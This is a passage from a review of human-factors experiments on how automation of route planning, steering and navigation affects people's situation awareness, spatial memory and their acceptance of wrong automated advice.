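Marquez and Cummings (2008), in *Design and Evaluation of Path Planning Decision Support for Planetary Surface Exploration*, studied a task even closer to choosing a route. The Apollo 14 astronauts had to re-plan a moonwalk with a laminated paper map. They had a poor idea of where they were, fell behind schedule and gave up on reaching the rim of Cone Crater. Marquez and Cummings built a planning program with a map of that area and gave it to 27 volunteers, mostly graduate students. The volunteers had to plan paths from a fixed start to a fixed goal through a designated area, avoiding obstacles and keeping the cost as low as possible.

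The cost depended on sunlight, because slopes on the Moon are hard to make out in bad light. In the easier trials it was

cos(2φ) + 2,

where φ is the elevation of the sun minus the slope of the ground. The cost is 1 when φ is 90 degrees, with the sun high overhead, and 3 when φ is zero. In the harder trials the program multiplied this by

cos(2θ) + 2,

where θ is the angle between the sun's compass direction and the direction of travel. Walking over flat ground straight towards a sun on the horizon therefore costs 9, the worst possible value. Marquez and Cummings chose these formulas because people rarely plan a walk around the position of the sun. Participants could not simply look for the shortest path.

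The experiment compared two intermediate levels of automation. At the lower level, the participant placed every waypoint and the computer calculated the cost. At the higher level, the participant placed a single waypoint in the designated area and the computer drew the lowest-cost path through it to the goal. Participants could adjust the result at either level.

| Measure | Lower level | Higher level |
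|---|---|---|
| Cost above the minimum, easier trials | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| Cost above the minimum, harder trials | 15.5% | 0.3% |
| Average time to finish | 242 s | 162 s |
| Awareness questions answered correctly, out of 4 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

The higher level of automation produced better paths and took two-thirds as long, but participants' awareness fell. After each trial, they answered one question about what the display had shown, such as the position of the sun, and one about how the cost worked, such as how it would change if the sun moved. Of the 27 participants, 12 answered all four questions correctly at the lower level, and only one did at the higher level.

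Marquez and Cummings attribute this to how people explored the problem. When people placed the waypoints themselves, they spent nearly half their time moving, adding and deleting them, and saw how each change affected the path's cost. When the computer drew the path, they mostly asked for a new one and compared the total costs. They could get an excellent path without learning why it was excellent. But they also spent 80 seconds less on each problem, and might have known less for that reason alone. Making everyone study the map for the same time would separate the two explanations.

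This study also used a fixed order, but always put the higher level of automation last. Practice should have raised the later scores, but they fell. Tiredness or harder questions in the later trials could explain the drop. However, Dao and colleagues put the automated condition first and also found it worse, so no single order effect, whether practice or fatigue, can explain both results.

Marquez and Cummings also review three earlier experiments on planning flight paths with a computer. In one, Johnson, Ren, Kuchar and Oman (2002) gave people 20 to 125 seconds to re-plan a route. Full automation, here a complete but imperfect suggested route, helped most when people had less than 30 seconds. With more time the differences shrank, and at around one minute people did worse with more help. Pace seems to affect the quality of decisions as well as awareness.

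The planning program never failed in the 2008 experiment, but a follow-up came closer to testing failure. In *Human-Automated Path Planning Optimization and Decision Support*, Cummings, Marquez and Roy had 34 people plan paths with accurate cost estimates and then with inaccurate ones. In the most complex trials, which combined energy use with sunlight, the final paths were 6.5% above the minimum cost with accurate estimates and 10.5% above it with inaccurate ones. People also had trouble recognising when to stop adjusting. Only 2% of the final paths were worse than the participant's first attempt when the estimates were accurate, but 12 of the 34 people made their path worse in the most complex trials when they were inaccurate.

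This was still not a test of recovery, because the program kept running throughout, and Cummings and colleagues told people beforehand that the estimates were inaccurate and showed them examples of the errors. They also did not measure awareness or vary the level of automation, so we can't tell from the results whether people who had done more of the planning would have coped better.

### Steering a ship along a set course

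In the experiments on flight paths and moonwalks, the computer took over part of the choice. Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues automated the steering instead in *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?* (2023). Sixteen students at the Technische Universität Berlin, none with a boating licence, sailed a simulated 75-metre cargo ship through the Isefjord in Denmark. Each student steered one stretch with a joystick, and an autopilot steered the other along a similar route. On both stretches, a tablet that served as an electronic chart showed the route.

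Half of the students also had demanding side tasks, such as memorising a four-digit number when a phone rang and repeating it a minute later, while the other half had only simple ones. Müller-Plath and colleagues froze the simulation three times on each route and asked six SAGAT questions, two for each level of situation awareness.

Awareness was lower with the autopilot, and nearly all of the difference was in projection. The students' understanding of the current situation and their overall perception did not fall significantly, although they were worse at reporting how many ships were within half a nautical mile. Müller-Plath and colleagues ran about thirty significance tests, so one or two should have come out positive by chance, and the result about nearby ships could be one of them. The projection result (p = 0.0001) is too strong to explain that way.

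It is less clear that the students had become worse at predicting. The two projection questions asked how far away the next waypoint was and how the ship would change course there. Both answers depended on information from the tablet, which anyone steering by hand needs every few minutes but someone on autopilot doesn't. The students may just have stopped keeping track of what they no longer used. The reason matters little in a takeover, because a helmsman who doesn't know that a turn is coming will miss it if the autopilot stops just before the waypoint.

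A control question supports this interpretation. Müller-Plath and colleagues also asked students which buildings and other structures were visible on the shore, a question unrelated to steering. Students answered it better on autopilot, so they had not stopped paying attention altogether. Some of their attention had apparently moved from the chart to the scenery.

The autopilot reduced awareness about as much among students kept busier by side tasks as among the others, and awareness was lowest among busy students on autopilot. If automation protects awareness by relieving overloaded people, as Kaber and Endsley suggested for the boxes, the autopilot should have done less harm to the busier students. With only eight students in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

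One advantage over the other two designs is that Müller-Plath and colleagues randomised whether each student steered by hand on the first route or the second, so neither practice nor fatigue should favour one condition. But the autopilot worked perfectly, so no student had to take over steering from it.

### More autonomous robots, better decisions

A study in the journal *PNAS Nexus* appears to point the other way. Schlafly, Prabhakar and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative robots can augment human cognition in regret-sensitive tasks*, put 25 experienced video-game players in a virtual city, where they collected treasure and avoided adversaries. Three robots scouted the streets and marked possible adversaries on a small map in the player's view. Players did some trials without robots and the others with one of four ways of directing them:

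- **Waypoint control:** the player drew a separate path for each robot, which took 12 actions to redirect all three.
- **User coverage control:** the player shaded an area on a tablet, which took three actions, and the robots divided it among themselves.
- **Shared coverage control:** the robots gave equal weight to the player's shaded area and to their own priorities.
- **Fully autonomous coverage control:** the robots decided where to look without any instructions.

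Schlafly and colleagues scored each turn a player took by its "regret". At every intersection, a program estimated how many points each possible turn would earn by searching six intersections ahead, a total of 4⁶ = 4,096 paths with four directions at each intersection. Regret is the difference in points between the best turn and the player's turn, divided by the difference between the best turn and the worst. If the best turn was worth six points, the worst four and the player's five, the regret was one half. The program used only information the player also had, so the measure did not penalize players for the robots' poor scouting.

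As the robots became more autonomous, players made turns with less regret. Their hearts also beat more slowly, which Schlafly and colleagues take as a sign of spare mental capacity. The effect on the final score was weaker. Only players with shared control scored significantly better than those with no robots (p = 0.031), and that difference would not be significant after a strict correction for the four comparisons. With full autonomy, players decided well but had no way to tell the robots where they meant to go next.

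These results don't contradict the 1995 experiment, because the player chose every turn in every condition. The robots took over scouting, and more autonomy mainly spared players the work of directing them. The equivalent in a car would be a traffic display that automatically selects which roads to check, so the driver doesn't have to request each one. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens would call this automating the acquisition of information, and the driver still chooses the route. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on people working with AI, similarly concludes that more autonomy can help or hurt, depending partly on how person and machine share control.

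The study also doesn't show what the players knew. Regret measures how well someone uses the available information, and a player can choose a good turn by glancing at the map without remembering any of it. The robots also never broke down. If the markers had disappeared, a player who had come to depend on the map and stopped looking for adversaries in the street might have done badly.

### A veto that hardly anyone used

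*The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences* (Reynolds, 2009), a master's thesis on unmanned aircraft, compared the consent level, at which a person must approve an action, with the veto level, at which the person only has the chance to stop it. The participants were 24 students, of whom eight were training as pilots, eight as air traffic controllers and eight in human factors. Each student used both levels, in random order.

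The aircraft followed preset waypoints without help at both levels. The levels differed in how students dealt with the photographs it took. A program marked the vehicles it classified as threats and was right 80% of the time. At the consent level, nothing happened until the student accepted or rejected the image. At the veto level, the program processed the image after 15 seconds unless the student stepped in.

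| Measure | Consent level | Veto level |
|---|---|---|
| Images judged correctly | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| Time per image | 3.5 s | 3.7 s |
| Self-rated awareness, out of 5 | 4.15 | 4.19 |

None of these differences was significant, and neither was the difference in workload. This doesn't show that the two levels have the same effect, because the students did practically the same job under both. They took under four seconds per image on average, long before the program would have acted, and no student let it process more than one image. Reynolds had also offered $100 to the best performer, which gave them a good reason not to wait.

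The measure of awareness was also weak because students rated themselves. Those who had missed a warning light or an intruding aircraft usually didn't realize it, and ratings were high regardless of performance.

Reynolds cites two earlier experiments with more definite results. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) found greater awareness and efficiency at the consent level than at the veto level, and Ruff and colleagues (2004) found higher workload and poorer performance at the veto level. In their process-control experiment, Lorenz and colleagues found better recovery with a veto than with recommendations alone, but they did not test a consent level. The two sets of results therefore don't conflict directly, but they give no reason to assume that the same level would be best for both awareness and recovery.

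An experiment described in *Teammates Instead of Tools* tested more levels of automation. Participants monitored four software agents that identified targets. They worked manually, with advice, with automation that needed their consent, and with automation they could veto, in rotating order. The researchers measured trust, stress, workload and decision making, among other things, but not situation awareness.

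### Who had to take over?

Some recent research on ships concerns what a collision-avoidance program should show its user. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) reports four experienced mariners' views on explanations of why a program chose one manoeuvre over another. Madsen and colleagues showed suggested manoeuvres on an electronic chart to seven senior navigators, to explore how much of the program's reasoning navigators need to see. Groups this small can reveal what mariners find useful, but they can't establish whether explanations keep people aware or help them recover from failures. In the simulation with four mariners, the program also had perfect data on the other ships' positions, so it couldn't make mistakes caused by faulty sensors.

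*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* comes much closer to testing recovery from failure. In the experiment, 32 people, some of them navigators and some gamers, remotely supervised simulated ships that sailed themselves. They watched one ship or three, for five minutes or 30, with or without a decision support system. Then something went wrong, and they had 20 or 60 seconds to deal with it.

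Each participant faced two kinds of emergency. In a handover, the automation detected the critical event and gave control to the person. In a takeover, the person had to notice the event first. This design separates two parts of the out-of-the-loop problem, noticing an event and responding to it. The 1995 experiment could not separate them because its failure was obvious to everyone. Participants' background as navigators or gamers affected performance in combination with other conditions, such as having several vessels to supervise.

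| Experiment | What the computer took over | What the experiment tested |
|---|---|---|
| Dao and colleagues | Choosing a path around traffic | Awareness only |
| Marquez and Cummings | Drawing most of a walking route | Awareness and path quality |
| Cummings and colleagues | Estimating the cost of a route | Path quality, with a warning that the estimates were wrong |
| Müller-Plath and colleagues | Steering a ship | Awareness only |
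| Schlafly and colleagues | Directing scouts | Decision quality and mental capacity |
| Reynolds | Processing images after a delay | Accuracy, speed, workload and self-rated awareness |
| *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* | Sailing one or more ships | Intervention in an emergency |

Only the experiment on remote supervision required people to take control in an emergency. It can't confirm the 1995 result about recovery, because every participant had been watching an automated ship beforehand. Comparing five minutes of watching with 30 can show whether more time out of the loop does more harm, but not how much harm comes from being out of the loop at all. Measuring that would require another group that steered the ship by hand until the emergency began.

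## Do people who follow satellite navigation know less of the way when it is taken away?

People who follow satellite navigation tend to remember less of the way than people who work it out themselves. However, in an experiment that varied how much the system did, the most automated version did not have the worst results. In most of the experiments on pilots and ships, participants never had to work without the automation, whereas the walkers studied here did. But the walkers needed to know a fixed street layout, while participants in the 1995 experiment needed to know about moving traffic.

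### Four ways to walk through Zurich

Brügger, Richter and Fabrikant (2019), in *How does navigation system behavior influence human behavior?*, sent 64 people, mostly students, along an 800-metre route through a part of Zurich they didn't know. The route had 14 intersections and six turns. Everyone carried a tablet with the route already drawn on a map, so none of them chose the route. The systems differed in whether the walker or the system found the walker's position and picked out landmarks.

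The tablet showed the walker's position as a blue dot, either all the time or for ten seconds when the walker pressed a button. It also either vibrated and labelled three landmarks (a house, a pair of flagpoles and a bus stop) as the walker approached them, or left the walker to choose three places and type a few words about each. Brügger and colleagues randomly assigned 16 people to each of the four resulting systems.

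At the destination, the walkers learned that they had lost their keys on the way and that the tablet's battery was flat. They had to retrace their exact route from memory. They had known to expect a second task, but not what it was. If someone took a wrong turn, the experimenter called them back to choose again.

| Who picked out landmarks | How the position appeared | People who took a wrong turn on the way back, out of 16 |
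|---|---|---|
| Walker | On request | 3 |
| Walker | Always | 3 |
| Tablet | On request | 10 |
| Tablet | Always | 6 |

Nobody made an error on the way out. The four groups took about the same time, just over nine minutes on average, even though the people who typed had to stop two or three times. On the way back, the average number of errors differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.034).

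Most of that difference comes from the landmarks. Six of the 32 people who chose their own landmarks went wrong, against 16 of the 32 who received labels, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. Position showed the opposite pattern, with 13 of the 32 people who had the button going wrong, against nine of the 32 who had the permanent dot, but that difference could easily be chance. Brügger and colleagues had expected the fully automated system to do the most harm, but it came third out of four.

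They point out that the two position settings were close together on the ten-level scale of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (levels 8 and 10), while the landmark settings were far apart (levels 1 and 9). This could explain a small effect of position but not a reversed one. To explain the reversal, they look at the worst group, whose members pressed the position button a median of 14 times, compared with three in the other group that had the button. Members of the worst group also moved and zoomed the map a lot, which may have kept their eyes off the street. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the other group with the button handled the map about as much and only three of its members got lost.

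We also can't tell from the landmark result whether typing descriptions improved people's memory of the route or the labels made it worse, because no group walked without either feature. Typing a description is an extra task as well as a lower level of automation. Someone who has to write down three places that matter for the route may guess that they will need them later, and writing about a place is a good way to remember it. The vibrations, on the other hand, drew the other walkers' attention to the tablet at moments they hadn't chosen. The result is still useful to a designer, because the people who typed remembered more of the route and arrived no later.

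Brügger and colleagues also fitted everyone with eye-tracking glasses. Only 26 of the 64 people had usable recordings, six to eight in each group, so the researchers ran no statistical tests. They measured the average time people's eyes rested on one spot in each of 13 stretches of the route. On the way out, these pauses were long at first, shorter in a quiet street in the middle and longer again towards the end, whichever system people used. On the way back there was no clear pattern. The researchers did not identify what people were looking at, so the results do not show whether the more automated systems kept people's eyes on the screen.

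The walkers were largely unaware of any problem. All four groups rated the return journey as fairly easy, and easier after walking it than before, although a third of the walkers had made a mistake. The groups also took about the same time to get back. In the 1995 experiment the harm from automation appeared as slower decisions, but timing alone would not have revealed it in these walkers.

### Position on request

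An earlier experiment that Brügger and colleagues cite gave a different result for position. Parush, Ahuvia and Erev (2007) had people find their way around a virtual building. The system showed their position either continuously or on request, and Parush and colleagues also tried quizzing them occasionally about where they were. People learned more about the building when they had to ask for their position, and also when they were quizzed.

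The quizzes fit the Zurich result well. Like typing a description, a quiz makes people relate what they see to where they are, though it also warns them that they will be tested. The benefit of asking for one's position doesn't fit. One possible reason is that people in the building had to work out where to go, so they needed to keep track of their position between requests. In Zurich, the line on the map showed people every turn, so hiding the dot may have given them a button to press but little reason to think. If so, withholding information keeps people involved only when they need it to make a decision of their own.

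### Choosing the way or just moving along it

To test whether choosing a route matters in itself, an experimenter has to separate the choice from what normally comes with it, such as walking, looking around and spending longer in a place. Chrastil and Warren (2011) reviewed the research in *Active and passive contributions to spatial learning* and found "little evidence as yet" that making decisions while exploring helped people learn. They then ran two experiments in a virtual hedge maze, each testing a different kind of spatial knowledge.

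Researchers commonly distinguish landmark, route and survey knowledge, as *Acquisition of landmark, route, and survey knowledge in a wayfinding task* explains. Landmark knowledge is remembering what distinctive objects look like. Route knowledge is a sequence of turns, such as left at the church and then right at the school. Survey knowledge is like a map in the head, with distances and directions, and lets a person cut straight across to a place they can't see. Chrastil and Warren add graph knowledge, which lies between route and survey knowledge. It is knowing which places connect to which, and it lets a person combine familiar stretches into a new detour.

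In the experiment on route and graph knowledge, Chrastil and Warren (2015), in *Active and Passive Spatial Learning in Human Navigation*, gave people ten minutes in a maze with eight objects hidden in side corridors. One group wore a headset and walked wherever they liked. An experimenter led each member of a second group by the arm along the exact path that someone in the first group had taken. A third group explored with a keyboard while seated, and a fourth watched a replay of a first-group member's walk. The two walking groups spent the same time in the same corridors and differed only in who chose the route. This avoids a weakness of the moonwalk experiment, in which people with more help also spent less time on each problem.

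Everybody then had to walk from one object to another within 30 seconds, 40 times over. On 40% of the trials a wall blocked one of the shortest paths, and people had 15 seconds more. Picking an object at random would be right 12.5% of the time. The first 64 participants got these results:

| Correct trials | Chose their own way | Followed someone else's path |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | 61% | 46% |
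| Watching a screen | 48% | 38% |

At first, the effect of choosing was not significant (p = 0.10), so Chrastil and Warren added 16 people to each of the walking groups. With 96 people, it was significant (p = 0.044). They acknowledge that checking the data and then recruiting more people makes a false positive more likely. One extra check can raise the usual 5% risk to about 8%, so the result is weaker evidence than a p-value of 0.044 would normally provide.

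Choosing their own way helped people most when the direct way was blocked. Among walkers, the advantage was clear on blocked trials (p = 0.013) and doubtful on the others (p = 0.081). People who had chosen their own way also found the shortest detour more often, whether they walked or used a screen. Among screen users, though, choosing made no significant difference to how often they reached the right object. That might be because those groups were smaller, or because decisions help mainly when people also feel themselves move. Older desktop experiments gave mixed results, and in one, people who watched somebody else explore did better than the explorers.

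In the other experiment, Chrastil and Warren (2013) tested survey knowledge in the same way. People explored a maze by walking, being pushed in a wheelchair, or watching a video, and either chose their path or followed one. Then the maze disappeared and they had to walk in a straight line to where an object had been. Choosing the path made no difference in any group, but people who had walked during exploration set off in a more accurate direction.

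Knowledge of how places connect, which people need to get round an obstacle, therefore depended on deciding the route. A driver who had always followed instructions might point towards home as accurately as one who had chosen the roads, but have more trouble if a bridge were closed. It is uncertain how far this applies to driving, because the clearest benefit of deciding was among people who were walking, whereas drivers are seated.

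These experiments also bear on whether carrying out an action keeps people involved. In the task with moving boxes, students recovered better if they had helped to carry out the actions. In the maze, people who walked without choosing the route did no better at finding objects than those who watched the replay. Chrastil and Warren conclude that driving to a party while a friend gives directions wouldn't help anyone find the way home. But they describe an experiment by von Stülpnagel and Steffens (2013) in which people who operated the controls while following spoken directions retraced the route better than people who only watched. People may be able to learn one sequence of turns by operating the controls but may need to choose the route themselves to learn how the streets fit together, though none of these experiments tested both.

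### Years of following instructions

Learning less about one route is a small loss if people can still learn the next one when they need to. A greater worry is that years of using satellite navigation might make people worse at finding their way in general. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) argue that it does. GPS, the Global Positioning System, is the satellite network behind most navigation apps.

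Dahmani and Bohbot describe an experiment by Ishikawa and colleagues (2008), which included the unaided group that the Zurich study lacked. People walked six routes with GPS, with a map, or unaided. An experimenter first led the unaided group along each route once. The GPS group was worse than the unaided group at pointing back to the start and drawing the route. But the unaided group had walked each route twice, and this extra practice could explain some or all of the difference. Dahmani and Bohbot also cite studies with similar results that compared GPS or other such guidance with traditional maps or with people guiding themselves.

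Dahmani and Bohbot asked 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, how many hours they had used GPS in their lives. The drivers then explored virtual mazes without it. In one maze, 12 paths led out from a central platform, with mountains, pyramids and other landmarks in the distance. The drivers saw the paths two at a time and had to learn which path in each pair hid an object. They could remember a movement ("go left when I see the pyramids") or a place ("the path just to the right of the pyramids"). Dahmani and Bohbot then paired the paths differently. Drivers who had memorised movements tended to go wrong, because the correct path might now be on the other side of its pair.

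Drivers who had used GPS for more hours did slightly worse on the first test with new pairs (r = −0.22). In a second maze, they drew poorer maps (r = −0.22) and noticed fewer landmarks (r = −0.26). Correlations of this size account for about 5% to 7% of the differences between people. These three come from a set of 33, because Dahmani and Bohbot compared three measures of GPS habits with 11 measures of navigation. Nine of the 33 were significant. Only one or two would be expected by chance if the measures were independent, but many of them overlap. People who used GPS more did not take longer to learn either maze.

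Three years later, 13 of the drivers returned for retesting. Those who had used GPS more since then had declined more in map drawing (r = −0.52) and on the second test with new pairs (r = −0.68), but not on the first (r = 0.05). With only 13 people, one or two unusual drivers can produce or hide a correlation. The plausible range for the strongest correlation was −0.10 to −0.91.

A correlation between GPS use and weak spatial memory can't show which causes the other. GPS might weaken people's spatial memory, or people with weak spatial memory might use GPS more. Something else might also cause both. For example, people who dislike exploring may use GPS more and pay less attention in a maze. Even following the same people for three years doesn't solve this, because the experimenters did not decide who used GPS more during that time.

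Dahmani and Bohbot try to rule out the second possibility with a questionnaire. Drivers who used GPS more did not rate their sense of direction any lower (r = 0.07), so they were probably not compensating for a weakness they knew about. But these ratings were a poor guide to ability. They were unrelated to performance in the second maze, and in the first maze people who rated themselves highly learned faster but then did worse when the pairs changed. A person can be bad at remembering places, get lost and turn to GPS without reporting a poor sense of direction. A better test would be to pick half of a group of drivers at random, have them do without GPS for several months, and then compare how well the two halves find their way in an unfamiliar place.

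Hours of use are also a rough measure of how much people leave to the system. A commuter who checks traffic every morning logs many hours of GPS use but may still choose the route. In two studies with 249 people, *How is GPS used?* found that people reported using GPS most often to estimate travel time and traffic, whatever their ability, and used it less in familiar places. However, people who used turn-by-turn directions more reported a poorer sense of direction, and those who felt more dependent on GPS navigated worse in a test.

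Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), in *GPS Use and Navigation Ability*, reviewed 23 studies and combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis. People who used GPS more knew less about their surroundings and rated their sense of direction lower. Hedrih (2024), in a news report on the review, *Use of GPS might reduce environmental knowledge and sense of direction*, describes both associations as very weak and adds that GPS use had no significant link with how well people found their way from one place to another. Miola and colleagues judged 69% of the studies to be at high risk of bias. They also think the influence may run both ways, with weak navigators relying on GPS and getting weaker as a result.

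*Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation* (Yavuz, He and colleagues, 2024) found no association between reliance on GPS and navigation performance. The case that GPS damages people's general navigation ability is therefore much weaker than the case that people learn less about a particular route when they follow it with GPS.

### Knowing the roads and knowing the traffic

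Knowledge of a route builds up over a journey and stays useful for years, whereas situation awareness concerns what is happening now and quickly goes out of date. The driver approaching the fork can have one without the other. A local who hasn't looked at the traffic display knows all three roads and where the bridge is, but not that a queue is growing there. A visitor who has just read the display knows about the queue, but might not be able to find the town road without instructions.

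After the expert system fails, the driver needs to know both the current delays and how the roads connect. The driver can see the delays at a glance as long as the traffic display works, but a driver who doesn't already know how the roads connect may not be able to learn this in six minutes.

Lapses of attention also affect memory of a route and awareness of traffic differently. A walker in Zurich who daydreamed for one minute out of nine might miss one turn and remember the rest. A driver who daydreamed for most of the trip but looked at the traffic just before the failure could answer every SAGAT question about it, while a driver who watched carefully for ten minutes and then looked away might miss the only change that mattered.

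Route knowledge and situation awareness overlap most in projection, the third level of situation awareness. To predict that the river road will be slow, the driver has to know that the bridge lies just past the fork and how fast the queue is growing. In the experiment with the simulated ship, students with an autopilot did worst on questions about the distance to the next waypoint and the turn there, which are partly questions about the route. Studies of satellite navigation are therefore reasonable supporting evidence that people take in less about the way ahead when a machine handles the navigation.

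These studies are poor evidence about how fast people take over. The walkers in Zurich knew that the tablet was dead, nothing important changed while they stood thinking at a corner, and the experimenter corrected their mistakes. A walker can take 20 seconds to remember a turn and still get home without an error, but a pilot with another aircraft ahead may not have that long.

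## What happens when the route advice is wrong?

The expert system in the 1995 experiment failed by stopping, but a program can also keep running and recommend the wrong route. The person then gets no signal to take over, so they have to notice the error before they can correct it.

Suppose the program in the car lacks its rule about growing queues and recommends the river road. A quick look at the traffic display seems to confirm the advice, because that road is the quickest at the moment. Only a driver who works out how much the queue will grow can tell that the advice is wrong. If the program had broken down instead, the driver would have to compare the three routes to choose one. A driver who gets wrong advice already has an answer and can stop checking once it seems right.

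Researchers call this kind of failure complacency or automation bias. Complacency, as Harbarth, Gößwein and colleagues (2024) describe it in *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations*, occurs when a person supervising an automated system checks it less than they should and performs worse as a result. Automation bias is the tendency to let a computer's output replace one's own judgement, and people show it when they follow wrong advice.

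Neither is easy to distinguish from sensible behaviour. Harbarth and colleagues cite Moray's (2003) objection that people with several jobs to do must choose where to look, and that leaving one job unchecked can be a reasonable strategy. If a program is wrong once in a thousand trips, a driver who checks one recommendation in fifty may be using their attention well, but will still occasionally take the wrong road.

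### Planning a flight around thunderstorms

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to re-plan flights that had run into bad weather. They randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of a planning program:

- **Sketching only:** the pilot drew a route on a map, one navigation point at a time, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
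- **Suggestions on request:** the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask for the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic suggestion:** the program also displayed a route of its own as soon as it detected a problem.

The pilot made the final choice in every version, so the second and third are forms of decision support.

In the third of four cases, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio faced scattered thunderstorms over a wide area. The program treated the weather forecast as certain. With the limits set to no turbulence and no precipitation, it produced an eastern route between two severe storms that might well grow and merge. A western route was better.

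| Version | Pilots who chose the poor eastern route | Pilots who explored more than one direction in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Suggestions on request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic suggestion | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report by Smith, McCoy and colleagues on the same experiment, states that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". The difference was between four pilots in a group of ten and one in another group of ten. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time, so how the pilots went wrong is more informative than how many did.

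Nine of the ten pilots who received an automatic suggestion explored more than one direction, more than in either of the other groups. Several worked out the western route, saw that moderate turbulence was forecast for its last third, and rejected it for that reason alone. They then went back to the eastern route without considering that the storms beside it might move. One said afterwards that he would prefer the western route to the one he had chosen. Layton and colleagues therefore reject blind overreliance as an explanation. The suggestion seems to have worked as a default that pilots kept once they had found a fault with the alternative.

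Sketching did not guarantee a good route either. The only sketcher who chose the eastern route did so without any suggestion, picking each leg to avoid the nearest storm and never comparing the two directions as a whole.

The first case suggests why drawing a route could help. To go around the north side of a storm, sketchers had to zoom in on the point where they would turn back south. There they could see how close the direct path came to the storm, and six of the ten chose a route farther from it. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 18 took its tighter path, most of them after viewing it on a map of the whole country, where the gap looked big enough. Both paths were reasonable in that case, but drawing the route had made the sketchers look at the place where a bad forecast would matter.

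This account is more specific than the general idea that taking part keeps people aware of what is happening. If it is right, entering the program's suggested route by hand will do little to protect a driver from bad advice, unless entering it involves looking at the queue at the bridge.

### Status or recommendation?

A program can also help without recommending an action. Crocoll and Coury (1990) compared two kinds of help in a simulated air-defence task, in which people had to identify aircraft and decide what to do about them. Some people received only status information, the computer's assessment of the aircraft, while others received a recommendation. Both kinds of help were useful when accurate, but when the computer was wrong, people with only status information did better than those with recommendations.

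One likely reason is that people given only status information must still make the decision themselves. While deciding what to do about an aircraft that is "probably hostile", they may notice that something doesn't fit. The equivalent in a car is a display that shows the delay on each road but does not recommend a route.

Status information can mislead people too. *Beyond Recommendations*, a 2024 study, had pilots choose an airport for a diversion. In one scenario, the AI system recommended Hanover, the airline's preference, without accounting for heavy traffic that made it a bad choice. One of eight pilots using the baseline version chose Hanover, compared with three, four and six of eight using the three AI versions. The group in which four chose it received no recommendation, only hints about each airport. The system had highlighted slightly wet runways in red at some of the other airports,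 including Berlin, which may have been enough to put pilots off them. Highlighting can act partly as a recommendation, although with groups of eight, the difference between four pilots and one could be chance.

### Giving reasons for a convoy's detours

Layton's pilots had to find the flaw in the suggested route themselves. A program that explained its advice might make such a flaw easier to spot. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea at the consent level in two experiments with 60 people each. Participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles in a simulated town while watching camera feeds for threats and answering questions from their commander. On each of three missions, a program called RoboLeader proposed six route changes, and the convoy changed course only if the participant agreed. Four of the six proposals were right and two were wrong,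 for a total of 12 right and six wrong across the missions.

Icons on a map marked possible dangers, and the commander sent messages saying whether each danger was real or had cleared. Participants could therefore work out the right answer without RoboLeader. In the first experiment the map showed only dangers on the current route, while in the second it also showed those on the proposed detour.

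Wright and colleagues also varied how much explanation came with the recommendation. One group received only the recommendation, another also received the reason, such as a possible roadside bomb, and a third received the reason and the number of hours since the report had come in. In the second experiment, the reasons were longer and listed how much weight the program gave each danger.

| What RoboLeader displayed | Wrong advice accepted, out of 6 (dangers on current route only) | Wrong advice accepted, out of 6 (dangers on both routes) | Right decisions, out of 18 (current route only) | Right decisions, out of 18 (both routes) |
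|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 1.00 | 14.1 | 13.2 |
| Recommendation and reason | 1.14 | 0.90 | 15.7 | 13.3 |
| Recommendation, reason and age of report | 2.65 | 1.50 | 14.7 | 13.4 |

In the first experiment, participants accepted wrong advice about two-thirds less often when RoboLeader gave a reason for it (p = 0.001). Adding the age of the report undid most of that improvement (p = 0.016). Participants knew what the age meant, but nobody had told them how to use it, and Wright and colleagues think this ambiguity led them to defer to RoboLeader. Participants made the fewest mistakes when RoboLeader gave only the reason, but they also trusted it least then, so a high trust rating is poor evidence that people are using a system safely.

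Some of what Wright and colleagues count as complacency in the first experiment may have been caution. They told participants that the detour was at least as safe as the original route. Someone unsure whether a bomb was still on the original route could reasonably accept the detour, since the worst outcome was an unnecessary change of route.

In the second experiment, people accepted wrong advice far less often, even when they were given no reasons for it. For the group that received only the recommendation, the extra icons were the only change, and the average fell from 3.25 to 1.00. When people had the extra icons, explanations made no significant difference. Whether the added information also keeps people aware of the situation is a separate question. The comparison between experiments is weaker than the one between explanations, because Wright and colleagues used different people in each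 experiment and did not randomly assign people to the experiments.

Despite this improvement, participants in the second experiment made slightly fewer right decisions overall, because they also rejected between three and four of the 12 good recommendations, compared with about one in the first. People with the fuller map scored about 13 out of 18, not much better than the 12 they would have scored by accepting every recommendation. They had become more sceptical, but not much better at telling good advice from bad. Weighing the dangers on two routes may have been harder, and people took three to five seconds longer over each decision.

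### When reasons make people less careful

Harbarth and colleagues adapted the RoboLeader studies to an everyday task and found that giving reasons for the advice did harm. Ninety online participants each saw 19 traffic maps with an original route and an alternative, and had to choose the faster one. They believed that an AI system was recommending the alternative, but the researchers had prepared all the advice beforehand. The advice was right 15 times. It was wrong the other four times because the disruption on the map was not on the original route.

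Participants had no time limit and no second task to distract them, and they had been told that the system was not perfect. They still followed 46% of the wrong recommendations and 80% of the right ones. One group also received reasons, which named the disruption (such as an accident or snowfall) and explained why it was worth switching. The median participant in that group followed two of the four wrong recommendations, compared with one of four in the group without reasons. People given reasons were also slightly less likely to follow the right advice, so they were worse at telling right advice from wrong, not just more willing to agree.

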